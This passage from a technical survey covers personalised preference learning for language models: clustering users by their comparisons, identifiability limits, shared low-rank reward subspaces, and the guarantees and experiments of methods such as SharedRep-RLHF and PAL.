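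Park and colleagues describe the method as a combination of DPO and expectation-maximisation (EM), the standard way to fit a mixture of hidden groups. However, EM normally splits uncertain cases between groups, while Algorithm 6 puts each user entirely in one. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use the split version. They compute the probability that user $i$ belongs to cluster $k$,

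$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of user } i)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j \text{ of user } i)},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of cluster $k$ in the population. They then retrain each language model on everybody's comparisons, with weight $\gamma_{ik}$ on those of user $i$, and set $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all users. The same formulas work for linear reward models if one uses $P_k = \sigma(w_k^\top \hat B^\top x_{ij})$.

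### Placing a new user

For a user who was not in the training data, Park and colleagues freeze $\hat B$ and fit only that user's $r$ weights (their Algorithm 2). When the user has very few comparisons, picking one of the $K$ existing clusters by likelihood is safer.

Suppose a newcomer picks the long necklace answer, and then picks the warmer of two equally detailed answers that differ by 0.5 in warmth. The probability of these two choices is 0.77 × 0.62 = 0.48 under cluster 1, with weights (2, 1), 0.12 × 0.62 = 0.07 under cluster 2, with weights (−2, 1), and 0.23 × 0.82 = 0.19 under cluster 3, with weights (0, 3). The newcomer therefore goes to cluster 1. If the clusters are equally large, EM would give them probabilities of 64%, 10% and 26%, so after two choices cluster 2 is unlikely but cluster 3 is still plausible. Most of the evidence came from the necklace comparison, so a developer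 who can choose what to show newcomers should choose pairs for which the clusters predict different choices.

### Bad starts, empty clusters and the number of clusters

Algorithm 6 starts from $K$ random users, who may not come from $K$ different clusters. With five clusters of equal size, the chance that five random users all come from different clusters is 5!/5⁵, or about 4%. If two clusters hold 90% and 10% of the users, two random users come from different clusters only 18% of the time. The algorithm can recover, because users from a missing cluster will join whichever model fits them best and gradually shift it towards their preferences. But they may also remain a minority in that cluster. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood, which takes little compute for linear reward models but a lot for language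 models.

Starting with identical clusters is worse. The algorithm of Chidambaram and colleagues, as written, starts with $K$ copies of one language model and equal shares. Every user then has a $\gamma_{ik}$ of $1/K$, so all copies receive the same training signal. Something else, such as a different random order of the training data for each copy, has to make the copies differ.

A cluster can also end up empty. Algorithm 6 draws only $K$ users per round, so with five equally large clusters, any given cluster has a 33% chance of receiving nobody in a round, even if every assignment is correct. That does no harm by itself, because the cluster's model stays unchanged only until a later round assigns it users. But a model that started from an unusual user may never be the likeliest for anyone else, and then it stays as it was. Park and colleagues include no step to restart it. In k-means, a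 common fix is to restart the empty cluster from the user whom the current clusters fit worst, but here that user could be someone who answers at random.

The likelihood of the training data cannot determine $K$. An extra cluster can always copy an existing one, so the best attainable likelihood never falls as $K$ grows, and with $K = N$ each user can have their own cluster. Park and colleagues describe the trade-off between bias and variance but give no rule for choosing $K$, while Chidambaram and colleagues treat it as a setting to tune. One way to tune it is to hold back some of each user's comparisons, assign the user to a cluster using the rest, and check how well that cluster predicts the ones held back. This works poorly when each user has only five comparisons, because every comparison held back makes the assignment less reliable.

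These problems barely arise in the experiment by Park and colleagues, who used two clusters for five annotators, with 5,373 training comparisons per annotator. There are only 15 ways to split five people into two non-empty groups, so one could try them all.

### Too few comparisons per user

Suppose two clusters of equal size differ only in how often their members pick the first answer, with probability 0.7 in cluster 1 and 0.3 in cluster 2. These probabilities correspond to reward gaps of 0.85 and −0.85. Suppose also that we know the probabilities and only have to assign the users. Each vote for the first answer multiplies the odds in favour of cluster 1 by 7/3, and each vote for the second divides them by 7/3. A user therefore most likely belongs to the cluster that favours the answer they chose more often.

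With five comparisons, a member of cluster 1 goes to the wrong cluster if they pick the first answer at most twice. The probability of this is

$$0.3^5 + 5 \times 0.7 \times 0.3^4 + 10 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3^3 = 0.002 + 0.028 + 0.132 \approx 0.16.$$

With 15 comparisons, the error falls to 5%. These figures are for clusters that differ a lot. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the error with 15 comparisons would be 21%, and it would take about 65 comparisons per user to reduce it to 5%.

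No other rule makes fewer errors in this example, so EM cannot improve on the 16%, but it does record how uncertain each assignment is. A user who votes three to two for the first answer counts as 70% cluster 1 and 30% cluster 2, while a user who votes for it all five times counts as 99% cluster 1.

Hard assignment also distorts the weights, because the same votes determine both who is in a cluster and what its members appear to prefer. Cluster 1 receives the users who happened to vote mostly for the first answer, so its members appear to agree more than they do. The table gives the share of votes for the first answer among users assigned to cluster 1. The last column gives this share for a population without clusters, in which everyone votes by coin flip.

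| Comparisons per user | Users in the wrong cluster | Votes for the first answer in cluster 1 (true value 70%) | The same if everyone flips a coin (true value 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 22% | 79% | 75% |
| 5 | 16% | 75% | 69% |
| 15 | 5% | 71% | 60% |
| 25 | 2% | 70% | 58% |

With five comparisons each, users who choose at random split into one cluster that favours the first answer 69% of the time and another that favours the second just as often. These look almost the same as the real clusters in the example. The difference appears on a sixth comparison, which the random users' clusters predict correctly half the time and the real clusters predict correctly 63% of the time (it would be 70% if all assignments were right). Anyone who claims to have found clusters of users should therefore test them on comparisons not used in the assignment.

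Wrong assignments affect small clusters most. Suppose cluster 1 has 900 members and cluster 2 has 100, with five comparisons each and the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The objective in Algorithm 3 ignores cluster size, so it assigns about 147 members of cluster 1 to cluster 2, along with 84 of cluster 2's own members. Nearly two thirds of the people who get cluster 2's reward model therefore belong in cluster 1.

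EM accounts for the shares, so cluster 2 becomes the likelier one only when at least four of a user's five votes are for the second answer. If each user then gets the reward model of their most likely cluster, only 28 outsiders get the small cluster's model, but 47 of its 100 members get the majority's model.

### Comparisons without annotator identities

Many datasets don't record who made which comparison. Each comparison is then assigned to a cluster on its own, as in the first row of the table, and hard assignment produces two unanimous clusters whatever the true clusters are. Gao and Yang cluster single comparisons, so their groups need not match groups of people.

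A cleverer algorithm cannot fully solve this problem. Chidambaram and colleagues show why with a population in which half the people have reward weights $\theta$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, $-\theta$. For any difference vector $x$, the overall probability of picking the first response is

$$\tfrac12 \sigma(\theta^\top x) + \tfrac12 \sigma(-\theta^\top x) = \tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$. The result doesn't depend on $\theta$. A bitterly divided population, a mildly divided one and a population of coin-flippers all produce the same data, even with infinitely many users, as long as each contributes one comparison.

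Unequal shares help only in part. If 60% of people have weights $\theta$ and 40% have $-\theta$, they pick the first response with probability $0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(\theta^\top x)$. A population in which 20% have weights $\theta$ and 80% flip coins picks it with the same probability. Opposite tastes cancel one for one, so only the majority's surplus of 20% affects the probability, and the data can't be used to distinguish the 40% who hold the minority taste from people with no preference.

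If the number of types is finite and the difference vectors vary freely, this cancellation is the only obstacle, because logistic curves of different steepness cannot otherwise match each other exactly. Fang and colleagues describe two standards of identifiability. The strict standard requires the data to determine the parameters at every possible value, apart from the numbering of the clusters. The generic standard allows exceptions in a negligible (measure-zero) part of the parameter space. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) applies the generic standard to two types of user who each follow a Bradley–Terry model with a separate score for every item. A linear model with exactly two types fails the strict standard because the types might be exact opposites, but it can meet the generic one.

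Meeting the generic standard may be of little use in practice. Suppose half the users have a weight of 3 on detail and the other half have a weight of −1. When two responses differ by 0.2 in detail, 54.8% of users pick the more detailed one, compared with 55.0% if every user had a weight of 1. Telling these two populations apart with any confidence would take over 250,000 such comparisons. When the responses differ by 0.8, the figures are 61% and 69%, so most of the information is in pairs that differ a lot. Telling the populations apart also depends on the exact shape of the logistic curve, which is an assumption about how people make mistakes.

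*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no M-estimator (a method that optimises an average over the data) can consistently estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across users. A developer without that information may therefore be unable to tell even how divided the users are.

Chidambaram and colleagues propose that each user pick the best of three responses instead of two. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for half the population and −2, 0 and 2 for the other half. If people choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, the first half picks the three responses 87%, 12% and 2% of the time, and the second half does the reverse. The middle response then gets 12% of all votes, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random. With only two of the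 three responses to choose from, votes would split evenly in both cases, so the totals couldn't distinguish this population from one choosing at random.

In general, one choice among three options from each user determines the whole distribution of reward weights, given infinitely many users, enough variation in the features and some mild further conditions. Chidambaram and colleagues take this result from work in econometrics by Fox and co-authors (2012). It doesn't establish how many users a developer needs.

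Another solution is to keep user identities, and even two comparisons per person help. If half the users pick the first answer with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3, then 29% of users pick it in both of two similar comparisons, since (0.49 + 0.09)/2 = 0.29. If every user flipped a coin, the figure would be 25%. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in pairwise data comes from lasting differences between people, from people who must choose without a clear preference, or from both. Forced choices without a clear preference behave like coin flips, so they probably wouldn't raise the figure above 25%.

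### Finding the subspace without a starting point

Because two comparisons per user reveal lasting differences, they also provide another way to estimate the subspace. A user's picked-minus-rejected difference vector is a very noisy estimate of that user's taste. If the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions, the average picked-minus-rejected vector is a positive multiple of the user's reward weights $\theta_i$. The product of two such vectors from the same user, the $d \times d$ matrix $x_{i1} x_{i2}^\top$, has an average that is a positive multiple of $\theta_i \theta_i^\top$. The average of these matrices over many users approaches a matrix of rank at most $r$, whose leading eigenvectors span the subspace containing the users' weights. Opposite tastes don't cancel, because $(-\theta_i)(-\theta_i)^\top$ equals $\theta_i \theta_i^\top$.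 One comparison per user would not be enough, because $x_{i1} x_{i1}^\top$ is the same whichever response the user picked.

*Meta-learning for mixed linear regression* (2020), by Kong and co-authors, builds a clustering method on this kind of estimate. Its data consist of many small regression tasks, each of which follows one of $K$ hidden weight vectors. Tasks correspond to users here, and the outcomes are numbers instead of choices. The method has three steps:

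1. Estimate the subspace from many "light" tasks, which need only two examples each.
2. Project a smaller number of "heavy" tasks, with many examples each, onto the subspace and cluster them there. This reduces the problem from $d$ dimensions to $K$.
3. Assign the light tasks to these clusters and use them to refine the estimates.

A follow-up, *Robust Meta-learning for Mixed Linear Regression with Small Batches* (2020), uses the likelihood to assign the light tasks, and its steps are designed to withstand corrupted data.

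Park and colleagues also estimate the subspace before clustering, but they use a non-convex search over $B$ and $N$ weight vectors, which needs a starting point, unlike an eigenvector computation. They also treat all users alike when clustering. Kong and co-authors form the clusters from the tasks with more data and then add the rest, which avoids the high error rates that come with five comparisons per user.

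The drawback is that every taste needs some heavy users. If a company's heavy users are paid annotators and its light users are customers, a taste found only among customers gets no cluster of its own. The eigenvector method also relies on well-behaved difference vectors, and there is no reason to expect difference vectors from language-model features to be normally distributed. For preference data, the method may be most useful as a starting point for Algorithm 1.

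The subspace can sometimes be found without user identities. *Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (2013) does this from single labelled examples with a method called Spectral Mirror. The method finds a direction that is a positive combination of the hidden weight vectors, flips all labels on the negative side of that direction, and recovers the subspace from the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix weighted by the flipped labels. If two exactly opposite tastes are equally common, the positive combination can be zero, leaving no direction to use for the flips. Even a perfect estimate of the subspace doesn't reveal which cluster each user belongs to. With one comparison per person and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, 30% of the assignments would still be wrong.

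## How much data the shared subspace saves

In the joint fit, all $Nm$ comparisons help to estimate the $dr$ entries of $B$, but only a user's own $m$ comparisons help with the $r$ entries of $w_i$. In a well-behaved regression, the squared error is roughly the number of unknowns divided by the number of observations. One would therefore hope for a squared error of about

$$\frac{dr}{Nm} + \frac{r}{m}$$

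per user, compared with $d/m$ for a separate model with $d$ weights. Recruiting more users makes the subspace easier to find, but it doesn't change the $r/m$.

Park and colleagues prove a weaker bound than this for each individual user, and even that requires the diversity condition.

### The guarantee for each user

Their Theorem 3.1 is about the language model $\hat\pi_i$ that Algorithm 1 picks for user $i$. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the average reward of language model $\pi$'s responses, according to user $i$'s true reward function. For Bradley–Terry choices, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every user satisfies

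$$J_i(\pi_{\text{tar}}) - J_i(\hat\pi_i) \le C_i \sqrt{c\left(\frac{\kappa^4\, r \log(\mathcal{N}/\alpha)}{Nm} + \frac{\kappa^2\,\big(r + \log(N/\alpha)\big)}{m}\right)},$$

where $c$ is a constant. (The theorem has one more term under the root, which one can make as small as one likes.)

The left side is the suboptimality gap, the reward that user $i$ loses by getting $\hat\pi_i$ instead of a target model $\pi_{\text{tar}}$. The target can be the best possible language model for that user.

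The coverage coefficient $C_i$ compares errors on the target's responses with errors on the responses that people compared. Each candidate reward function has an error in the average reward gap between the target and a reference model, and a root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. $C_i$ is the largest ratio of the first error to the second over all candidates. If the reference model supplied one response in each pair, and the target gives no response more than 100 times as often as the source of the other response did, then $C_i$ is at most 10. If the target often gives responses that rarely occur in the data, the bound becomes useless.

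The part of the formula with $Nm$ in the denominator is the error from estimating the subspace, and the other part is the error from estimating the user's own $r$ weights. $\mathcal{N}$ is a bracketing number, which measures how many different sets of reward functions the model can represent at a fine resolution. The factor $\kappa = 2 + e^{2R} + e^{-2R}$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward, accounts for lopsided choices. If nearly everyone picks the same response, the choice probability barely changes with the reward gap, so the choices reveal little about the gap's size.

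The proof first shows that the joint fit predicts choices well on average over all users. Under the diversity condition, this implies that the estimated subspace is also accurate. If $\hat B$ gets one direction wrong, this affects only the part of users' tastes that lies along that direction, which is $1/r$ of the total if tastes are evenly spread. The error in that direction can therefore be $r$ times the average prediction error, which explains the factor $r$ in the subspace term. Once the subspace is nearly right, each user's weights can be estimated by a logistic regression with $r$ unknowns.

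### Comparison with separate models

For a linear representation, $\log \mathcal{N}$ is at most about $dr + Nr$, times a logarithm. Inserting this and dropping constants and logarithms gives a squared error of

$$\frac{dr^2}{Nm} + \frac{r^2}{m} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{d}{m}.$$

With $d = 1024$, $r = 8$, $N = 1000$ and $m = 50$, the value is 1.31 + 1.28 = 2.6 for the shared model and 20.5 for separate models. Only the ratio is informative, and it favours the shared model by a factor of about 8. The values themselves are not errors that anyone would observe. For example, 20.5 is above 16, the largest possible squared error in a reward gap when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

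The ratio depends on the number of users and on $r$, but not on $m$, because both expressions are proportional to $1/m$. In this example the shared model has the smaller bound from 69 users upwards. Once $N$ exceeds $d$, the $r^2/m$ term is the larger part of that bound, so recruiting more users helps little. With $r = 32$, $r^2$ equals $d$, and the bound for the shared model is worse than $d/m$ however many users there are. The case for sharing therefore depends on tastes having few dimensions. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* supports this assumption with empirical work suggesting that a few latent factors often account for the variation in people's preferences. The potential saving is larger if each user has a whole matrix of reward parameters, as in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*.

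The factor of 8 reflects how the two bounds scale, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage at these sizes once all constants are included. The subspace term contains $\kappa^4$, while a comparable bound for separate models contains only $\kappa^2$. With rewards between −1 and 1, the extra factor of $\kappa^2$ is about 91, which more than cancels the factor of 8.

The other reason is that the proof assumes each user has enough comparisons, $m$, for the sample covariance of the condensed difference vectors to be within 10% of the true covariance for all candidate subspaces at once. For linear representations, Park and colleagues put the required number at around $d$, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,024 features, a user with 50 comparisons is far below that, so the theorem doesn't cover the users who most need a shared subspace.

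### New users and the limit for any method

Theorem 3.2 gives the same bound for a user who wasn't in the training data, except that $\log(N/\alpha)$ becomes $\log(1/\alpha)$ because the guarantee has to hold for one person instead of all $N$ at once. Park and colleagues assume that the newcomer also makes $m$ comparisons. But in their proof the newcomer's own data matter mainly for estimating the $r$ weights, so with $m_0$ comparisons the error would probably be the same subspace term plus about $r/m_0$. For ten comparisons this is 2.6 + 0.8 = 3.4, compared with $1024/10 = 102$ for a separate model. This assumes that the newcomer's weights lie in the subspace learned from the other users' data.

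Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound that applies to every method. For $r > 6$ and $m$ large enough, there are cases in which every method has a suboptimality gap of at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{r/m}$, where $\Lambda$ is a cap on the coverage coefficient. The construction comes from Zhu and colleagues' work on a single reward model. It has $r/3$ prompts with three possible responses each, and for each prompt the user slightly prefers either the first response or the second. Even a developer who knows the subspace perfectly has to learn $r/3$ unrelated facts about this user, and other users' comparisons don't help.

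With unlimited users, the upper bound for linear representations is proportional to $\sqrt{r^2/m}$ and the lower bound to $\sqrt{r/m}$. They differ by a factor of $\sqrt r$, or about 2.8 for $r = 8$. Park and colleagues do not close this gap for linear representations, but suggest that it can disappear for other classes where $\log \mathcal{N}$ is small. This seems too optimistic, because $\mathcal{N}$ covers the weights of all $N$ users as well as the representation, so $\log \mathcal{N}$ is at least of order $Nr$ and the $r^2/m$ term remains.

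### The guarantee for clusters

Theorem 3.4 bounds the suboptimality gap when users receive the language model of their cluster instead of a personal one. Averaged over users, and without constants, logarithms and a few smaller terms, the bound is

$$\left(\frac{rK}{m} + \frac{dr^2}{Nm} + \frac{r^2}{m} + D^2\right)^{1/4}.$$

The bias is $D$, the average label discrepancy between users and their clusters, and it falls as the number of clusters $K$ grows. The variance term $rK/m$ grows with $K$. With $r = 8$ and $m = 50$, it rises from 0.8 for 5 clusters to 8 for 50 clusters.

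The fourth root makes the rate slow. Each user would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to halve the variance part of the bound, whereas four times as many would do under Theorem 3.1. The proof first bounds how far the clusters' average log-likelihood falls short of what the best individual weights would achieve, and this shortfall is about $\sqrt{rK/m} + D$. The lost reward can be as large as the square root of the shortfall, which is how the fourth root arises. Park and colleagues credit the likelihood bound to Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), who analysed user clustering for any class of models in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*.

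The theorem also needs a stronger assumption, so Park and colleagues assume that the coverage coefficient is bounded for every language model, not just the target. This is necessary because the clustering algorithm doesn't choose language models by their worst case, and may pick one whose responses hardly occur in the data.

More importantly, the variance term $rK/m$ doesn't shrink with the number of users in a cluster, even though pooling comparisons is the main reason to form clusters. If 1,000 like-minded users form a single cluster and the subspace is known, the developer fits 8 weights to 50,000 comparisons. The squared error should then be around 8/50,000 = 0.00016, but the variance term is 8/50 = 0.16. At the other extreme, if every user has their own cluster, the variance term is $8 \times 1000/50 = 160$, although separate regressions in a known subspace have a squared error of only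 about $r/m = 0.16$. In both cases, the term is too large by a factor of $N = 1{,}000$.

So the theorem doesn't show that clusters help users with few comparisons, and it would be a mistake to choose $K$ by minimising the bound. Park and colleagues explain the slower rate by the need for a bound that holds for every possible assignment of users to clusters. But a rough count suggests that this need not cost so much. There are $K^N$ assignments, and allowing for all of them should add about $N \log K$ to the number of unknowns. Dividing by all $Nm$ comparisons gives

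$$\frac{\log K}{m} + \frac{rK}{Nm},$$

which for five clusters is 0.032 + 0.0008, compared with 0.8 for $rK/m$. If a proof along these lines works, pooling would make the cluster weights very accurate, and most of the remaining error would come from deciding who belongs where. That part depends on each user's own comparisons, so more users wouldn't reduce it.

### What the diversity condition adds

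All these upper bounds assume the diversity condition. In an appendix, Park and colleagues also analyse a variant of Algorithm 1 without it. The result is a bound on the total suboptimality gap over all users, and dividing by $N$ gives an average squared error of about

$$\frac{dr}{Nm} + \frac{r}{m},$$

which is the rate that one would hope for from counting unknowns. The proof doesn't need $m$ to be as large as $d$ either. Applied to a single user with $d$ free weights, the same theorem gives $d/m$ with the same power of $\kappa$, so the comparison with separate models is also fairer than before. The table shows both bounds for $d = 1024$, $r = 8$ and $m = 50$, again without constants and logarithms.

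| Users | Bound for each user, with the diversity condition | Bound for the average user, without it | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 132 | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| 100 | 14.4 | 1.8 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.32 | 20.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.18 | 20.5 |

For 1,000 users, the average bound is 63 times smaller than the bound for separate models. The first row also shows that the bound for each user is loose. Sharing a correct subspace reduces the number of unknowns even with ten users, so it probably does not make the estimates six times worse.

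Without diversity, however, an individual user has almost no guarantee. The appendix bounds a single user's squared error by about $(dr + Nr)/m$, which is 324 in the example with 1,000 users. The bound grows with $N$ because the proof allows for the possibility that one user bears the total error of all users. Suppose 999 users have tastes in seven directions and one user's tastes lie only in an eighth direction. A fit that misses the eighth direction is useless to that user, but it raises the average error by only a thousandth of that user's error. The diversity condition excludes such populations, so it affects which users benefit from sharing more than it affects the average benefit.

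A population with fewer than $r$ distinct weight vectors can't meet the condition, so Theorem 3.4 doesn't apply to five exact clusters with $r = 8$. Yet clustering should work best in that case, since $D$ would be zero. Reducing $r$ to 5 solves the problem if the five weight vectors are linearly independent, but the developer would have to know this in advance. If $r$ stays at 8, three columns of $\hat B$ fit only noise. This adds some variance for existing users, and those columns may not point in a useful direction for a newcomer with a new kind of taste.

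The experiment by Park and colleagues doesn't seem to meet the condition either. With five annotators, the condition could hold only for $r \le 5$, but each annotator's weights form a linear layer on top of a language model, and such layers normally have thousands of inputs. Good results in this experiment would therefore not be evidence for the theorem.

When $K$ is at least $r$, the condition can hold to different degrees. Let $\lambda_r$ be the $r$-th largest squared singular value of the matrix of users' weights, divided by $N$. It measures the strength of the weakest direction and equals $1/r$ when weight vectors of length 1 are spread evenly. The hidden constants in the bounds get worse as $\lambda_r$ falls further below $1/r$.

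The two readers of the necklace answers have weights (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which are scaled here to length 1. If half the population resembles each reader, the two values are 0.8 and 0.2, compared with 0.5 and 0.5 for an even spread. If 90% resemble the first reader and 10% the second, the values are 0.94 and 0.06. The tastes are the same, but the value for the weaker direction falls by more than two thirds because fewer people hold the minority taste.

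### Directions that few people care about

Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, work out how the error depends on $\lambda_r$. They study many related prediction tasks, one of which would be one user's choices here. Their results for classification cover the logistic model with difference vectors that follow a normal distribution with equal spread in all directions. They measure the error by the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and the true subspace, which is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 if the estimate misses a direction entirely. Without constants, the best achievable error is

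$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_r N m}} + \sqrt{\frac{d}{\lambda_r^2 N m^2}},$$

capped at 1. The estimator that achieves this is simple. For each user, code the choices as 1 or 0, multiply each difference vector by its code and take the average. Then stack the users' averages into an $N \times d$ matrix and use its $r$ leading right singular vectors as the subspace. This is close to the eigenvector method of Kong and co-authors and needs no starting point.

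For logistic choices, the guarantee holds with at least two comparisons per user, so it covers the users whom Theorem 3.1 leaves out. Cai and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor if $m$ is at least a constant times $r$ and $N$ is not exponentially large in $m$.

The diversity condition is now a special case. With an even spread, $\lambda_r = 1/r$, and the squared error is about $dr/(Nm) + dr^2/(Nm^2)$, with no $r^2/m$ term. For $d = 1024$, $r = 8$, $N = 1000$ and $m = 50$, the two terms are about 0.16 and 0.03. A new user's prediction error is at most the error of fitting their weights within the estimated subspace, plus a multiple of the squared subspace error. For least squares, the fitting error is about $r/m$, so the extra factor of $r$ in Park and colleagues' bound disappears in this setting. This suggests that the factor comes from their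 proof technique rather than the problem.

The formula also shows when it matters how the comparisons are distributed among users. As long as $m$ is well above $1/\lambda_r$, which is 8 in the example, the error depends almost only on the total $Nm$. Below that, it is better to have fewer users with more comparisons each. With 50,000 comparisons in total, the squared error is about 0.19 for 1,000 users with 50 comparisons, 0.43 for 10,000 users with 5 and 0.82 for 25,000 users with 2. (The lower bound doesn't cover the last two cases, so a better method might exist for them.)

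For small groups the result is less encouraging. Suppose 990 of 1,000 users share one taste and ten users share another, perpendicular to the first, and everyone's weights have length 1. Then $r = 2$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.01$. With 50 comparisons per user, the first part of the squared error is

$$\frac{d}{\lambda_2 N m} = \frac{1024}{0.01 \times 50{,}000} = \frac{1024}{500} \approx 2.$$

The 500 in the denominator is the number of comparisons that the ten users made themselves. The other 49,500 comparisons contain no information about the direction that only these users care about, so the estimate of that direction is no better than if they had pooled their own data and fitted all $d$ weights from scratch. The second part of the error is even larger, at about 4, so the guarantee is vacuous. With 100 users in the group, the two parts fall to 0.2 and 0.04.

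Cai and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a single user differs from everyone else. Earlier upper bounds for the squared error included an extra factor of $\lambda_1/\lambda_r$, the ratio of the strongest direction to the weakest, so they became useless as more ordinary users joined. In the example with ten dissenters, that factor is 99. The new rate for linear regression removes it. As long as $N$ is not much larger than $m$, the squared error for the single user's direction is $d/m$, which is much better than the earlier bounds but only matches the rate of a separate model for that user.

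The group does gain from sharing in the directions it has in common with others. If the ten users like detail and warmth to varying degrees, as everyone does, and also care about formality, then data from the rest of the population helps the model learn their preferences for detail and warmth. But suppose their weight on formality is 2, and two responses differ only in formality, by 1. A member of the group picks the more formal one with probability 0.88, while a model whose subspace lacks formality predicts 0.50. More comparisons from the same ten users could reveal the missing direction. If the developer has already frozen $\hat B$, however, even unlimited data from them can't correct the prediction.

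This matters especially when a developer trains for the worst-off group. Mukherjee and colleagues train the language model on the reward of whichever group has the lowest average reward, and bound the number of comparisons needed for a near-optimal result. If that group is small and has unusual preferences, its reward model is probably the least accurate, and everyone receives a language model trained on it. Their pessimistic reward estimates should limit the damage, but can't add a direction that is missing from the shared subspace.

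It is uncertain how far Cai and colleagues' rates carry over to real preference data. They assume that the subspace is exactly the same for everyone, that the developer knows $r$, and that each user makes the same number of comparisons. They can relax the assumption of equal spread by first rescaling the features, but only if the features follow a normal distribution and no direction has much less variance than the others. Features from language models may well violate these conditions. Gao and Yang's language model improved when they kept only 20 of 1,024 dimensions, which suggests that the variance of the difference vectors is concentrated in a few directions. If a small group cares about a direction along which responses also vary little, its comparisons contain even less information about that direction, and the group would probably do worse than these rates predict.

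## Versions of the shared model and their tests on preference data

Since 2024, researchers have proposed several reward models based on the form $\theta = Bw$. They differ in who gets their own $w$ and in how the developer finds it. SharedRep-RLHF has one $w$ for each known group, while PAL and LoRe fit a mixture for each user. P-ShareLoRA replaces the short vector $w$ with a matrix for each user, and LoCo-RLHF computes $w$ from facts the developer knows about the user, such as age and education. Many of the tests use simulated preferences, where the designers of the simulation determine how much users disagree.

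### Known groups: SharedRep-RLHF

Mukherjee and colleagues designed SharedRep-RLHF to improve on MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group and then trains the language model for the group with the lowest average reward. SharedRep-RLHF keeps that objective but fits $\theta_k = B w_k$ to all groups together.

The two main tests simulate a majority and a minority. In the first, a GPT-2 model writes film reviews. The majority scores them only on brevity, while the minority gives 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the second, a small Qwen model solves school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. Correct answers make up 20% of the score for both groups. The other 80% is brevity for the majority and patient, Socratic explanation for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score, and the last row gives that score when the same training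 uses the true rewards.

| Minority share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared model | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

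The shared model does better in every review test. In maths, it does better with minorities of up to 10% and worse with larger ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also measure how often the minority prefers a model's response to that of the model trained on the true rewards. In maths with a 20% minority, this rate is 22.8% for SharedRep-RLHF and 31.7% for separate models, although they describe SharedRep-RLHF as dominant on this measure in maths.

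The maths results are also erratic. Separate models score lower with 5% minority data than with 1%, and the shared model's score tends to fall as the minority grows. The stated margins of error are at most 0.004, so they probably leave out most of the variation between training runs.

It is not obvious why the shared model should help in these tests. There are only two groups, and $B$ has at least two columns (two for the reviews and 16 for the maths problems), so the rank limit has no effect. If the features are frozen, as in the model that Mukherjee and colleagues analyse, the best joint fit is the same as two separate fits.

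The gain may come from the training path. Both groups' comparisons update $B$, so early in training the minority's reward model also moves towards what the majority likes. This helps a tiny group when it shares some of the majority's preferences, such as brevity in the reviews. In maths, the groups want opposite styles, and a minority with enough data of its own would do better without the majority's influence.

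The formal guarantee, Lemma 3.3 of Mukherjee and colleagues, bounds the error for every group by about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $n$ counts the comparisons of all groups together, but this bound cannot hold in general. Suppose there are two groups and two columns, and the second group has made a single comparison. The joint fit can give each group its own column, so the second group's weights depend only on that one comparison, however much data the first group supplies. The proof factors a group's error vector out of a sum over all groups, which would be valid only if every group had the same error vector.

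### Mixtures of prototypes: PAL

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each user as a mixture of $K$ prototypes. PAL has two variants. In PAL-A, each user has an ideal point $u_i$, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point:

$$R_i(s,a) = -\big\|f(s,a) - f(u_i)\big\|^2, \qquad u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k.$$

All users share the prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and the function $f$, which is usually a small neural network on top of a language model's features. Only the mixture weights $w_{ik}$, which are non-negative and sum to one, differ between users.

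Ideal points can represent a preference for a moderate amount of a feature. A reader whose ideal answer has a detail score of 0.5 likes answers at 0.1 and 0.9 equally, and less than one at 0.5, while a reward that is linear in detail always favours one end of the scale. When $f$ is linear, PAL-A is a shared linear model with weights $Bw_i$ plus one quadratic term that is the same for everyone.

In PAL-B, each prototype is a function $g_k$ that turns the prompt into a direction:

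$$R_i(s,a) = f(a)^\top \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, g_k(s).$$

A prototype can therefore favour long answers to one kind of question and short answers to another. In both variants, a user with all their weight on one prototype belongs to a hard cluster.

Chen and colleagues prove that each user needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to $K$ instead of $d$, provided that there are at least about $d^2$ users. The condition comes from the $d \times d$ matrix in the quadratic term, which has to be estimated from all users' data together. With $d = 1{,}024$ features, this means about a million users. For a new user, the error bound has one term of order $\sqrt{K/m}$ and another that shrinks only as the number of training users grows.

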